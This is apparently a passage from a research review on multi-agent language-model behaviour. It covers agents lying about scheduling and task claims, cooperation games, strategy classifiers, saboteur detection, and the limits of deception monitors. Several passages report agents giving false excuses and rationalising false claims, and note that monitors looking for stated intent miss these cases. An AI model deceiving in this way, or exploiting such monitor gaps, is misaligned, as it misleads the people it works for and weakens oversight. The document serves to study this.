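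A model's honesty in one situation also did not reliably predict its honesty in another. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main experiment. But in a version where a colleague asked Alice for a meeting that happened to clash with Bob's only free slot, the model used the meeting as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs, presenting it as fixed although it could easily have been moved. That version also had stricter confidentiality instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

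### Guessing at hidden reasons

The agents often doubted each other. Taraz and colleagues had another language model search the agents' records from 82 runs with strong confidentiality instructions. It found 187 occasions on which an agent suspected or concluded that another wasn't telling the truth. Agents typically became suspicious when another agent cited an obstacle that would have been easy to work around, or gave a reason that closely resembled their own excuse. The search recorded only what the agents believed, so it doesn't show how often they were right.

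One guess can be checked because both data scientists always wanted to avoid Bob. In 62 of the 82 runs, one data scientist's agent considered that the other data scientist might want this too. It usually got the idea from its own employee's secret.

Bob's agent had no such secret to reason from. In 38 runs of the main experiment, the researchers' checks did not establish that either data scientist's agent had directly revealed the problem. Bob's agent explicitly considered in only 8 of these runs that somebody might be avoiding him. It dismissed the idea in 6 and left it open in 2, although the idea was correct every time. In a typical case, the agent looked through Bob's messages with the two women, found the messages friendly and dropped the idea.

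Reasoning from one's own situation worked here because the designers had given Alice and Carol the same secret. In one run, Alice's agent suspected that Carol might also be avoiding Bob, so it stopped pressing her to take the task and offered to go to their manager together. In other settings, a buyer's agent hiding a cash shortage might guess correctly that a supplier is hiding one too, but it could also suspect a shortage where there is none.

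### Records of dealings with other people

A buyer that has never dealt with a supplier may have to rely on the supplier's record with others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use such records as well as they use their own experience. Six models played four games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. The scores below are average payoffs, scaled so that players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

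| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game | 0.07 |
| Repeated games with the same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, with their recent records | 0.32 |
| As above, plus the records of the partners' past partners | 0.23 |

The models cooperated less when they had the fuller records, which can show whether a player defected without cause or to punish an earlier defector. In theory, records can support as much cooperation as repeated dealings, and this extra information should help. In additional tests on the prisoner's dilemma, longer records also tended to reduce cooperation.

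When the models explained their choices in games with new partners, they mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions or strategies 58% of the time. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Timing may partly explain this, because players lack a history only at the beginning and cooperation may have declined as the game went on.

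A buyer's agent that reads other customers' reviews could show the same bias and reject a supplier over a single bad review while ignoring the good ones. Changing the incentives worked better than supplying records. When players could agree on binding payments that depended on each player's actions, the average score was 0.80.

### Recognising a strategy from moves

Another approach leaves the judgement to a program trained on examples of play. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, generated moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from four known strategies:

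- always cooperate
- always defect
- *tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last move
- *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats a move that went well and otherwise changes it

They then trained several programs to identify the strategy behind a sequence of moves. When 5% of the moves were random errors, the best program, a neural network that processes moves in order, was correct in about 94% of cases.

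That figure applies to artificial players, whose strategies the researchers had chosen. They then used the network on games between language models, whose true strategies were unknown. They kept only the cases in which the network gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. Among these, the network classified GPT-4o as always defecting in about 10% of cases, and most often classified Llama 3.1 as playing win-stay, lose-shift.

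Confidence above 0.9 means only that one of the four strategies fits much better than the other three. As with any fixed list of types, the network may assign high confidence to the nearest strategy when the true one is not on the list. Some sequences also fit more than one label. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, three of the four strategies produce the same moves, and only a defection by the partner could distinguish them. Huynh and colleagues therefore added rules that label each sequence with every strategy consistent with its moves.

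The term "behavioural intentions" is used here for strategies, meaning rules for choosing the next move, and doesn't attribute real goals to the models. A supplier may play tit-for-tat because it wants a lasting partnership or because it is waiting for a bigger order. Moves may also reflect a misunderstanding. In games where the aim was to keep penalties low, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to try to maximise them when the instructions were in Vietnamese and the amounts were very small. Anyone who saw only its moves would have thought it preferred to defect.

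### Who knows the right answer

The agents ranked the saboteur last 95% of the time, but every group contained exactly one saboteur. This detection rate doesn't show how reliable an accusation would be when some groups have no saboteur. Agents would still rank someone last in an honest group, so if only one group in ten contained a saboteur, about nine in ten of the parties ranked last would be honest.

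The scores do not solve this problem, because under the beta system the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. This was well below the 0.75 to 0.80 of honest parties but close to the 0.5 of a stranger, because agents reported little negative evidence about the saboteur. The twenty games were also not independent tests, since an agent that had identified the saboteur started the next game with a low score for it. The aviation board's agent was always the saboteur, so some of the distrust may have been due to its role as a safety regulator.

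Those tests at least had a clear answer, because the designers wrote the saboteur's instructions. Those instructions are part of the type that a buyer wants to infer, so the label is useful even if the model has no wishes of its own. Smith and colleagues doubt that such examples can show whether a detector would recognise strategic deception that nobody requested. In one scenario they examine, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own posture and facial expression, as though it were writing fiction, so it may not have been trying to fool anyone.

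Other apparent lies also have ordinary explanations. In an early version of another test, a user asked a question about viruses, said the right answer would help build a biological weapon, and asked for a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, which a simple scoring rule would count as deception, but it often then said it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini maintained this so firmly that they think the prompt may have changed what it believed about itself, in which case its answers were honest.

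Written reasoning can help to label examples, but a detector tested only on deception that a model spells out might miss unstated deception. Detection can be difficult even when the reasoning is available. In the office experiment, 41 agents made false claims about their tasks, and 20 of them had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. By the time they posted it, 18 of those 20 had reasoned away their doubt, often by deciding that the claim was a fair way to present the facts. Taraz and colleagues warn that a monitor looking for a stated intention to deceive would miss most of these cases.

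Their labels also depended on that reasoning. If an agent gave a true but secondary reason, they counted it as misdirection only if its earlier reasoning showed that it knew the real reason was different. Two agents could therefore send the same message and receive different labels.

A buyer sees the message from a supplier's agent but seldom learns what that agent meant to do. It sees deliveries only from suppliers it trusted enough to order from. If the buyer's agent mistakes hard bargainers for cheats, it will turn them away and never learn that they would have delivered.
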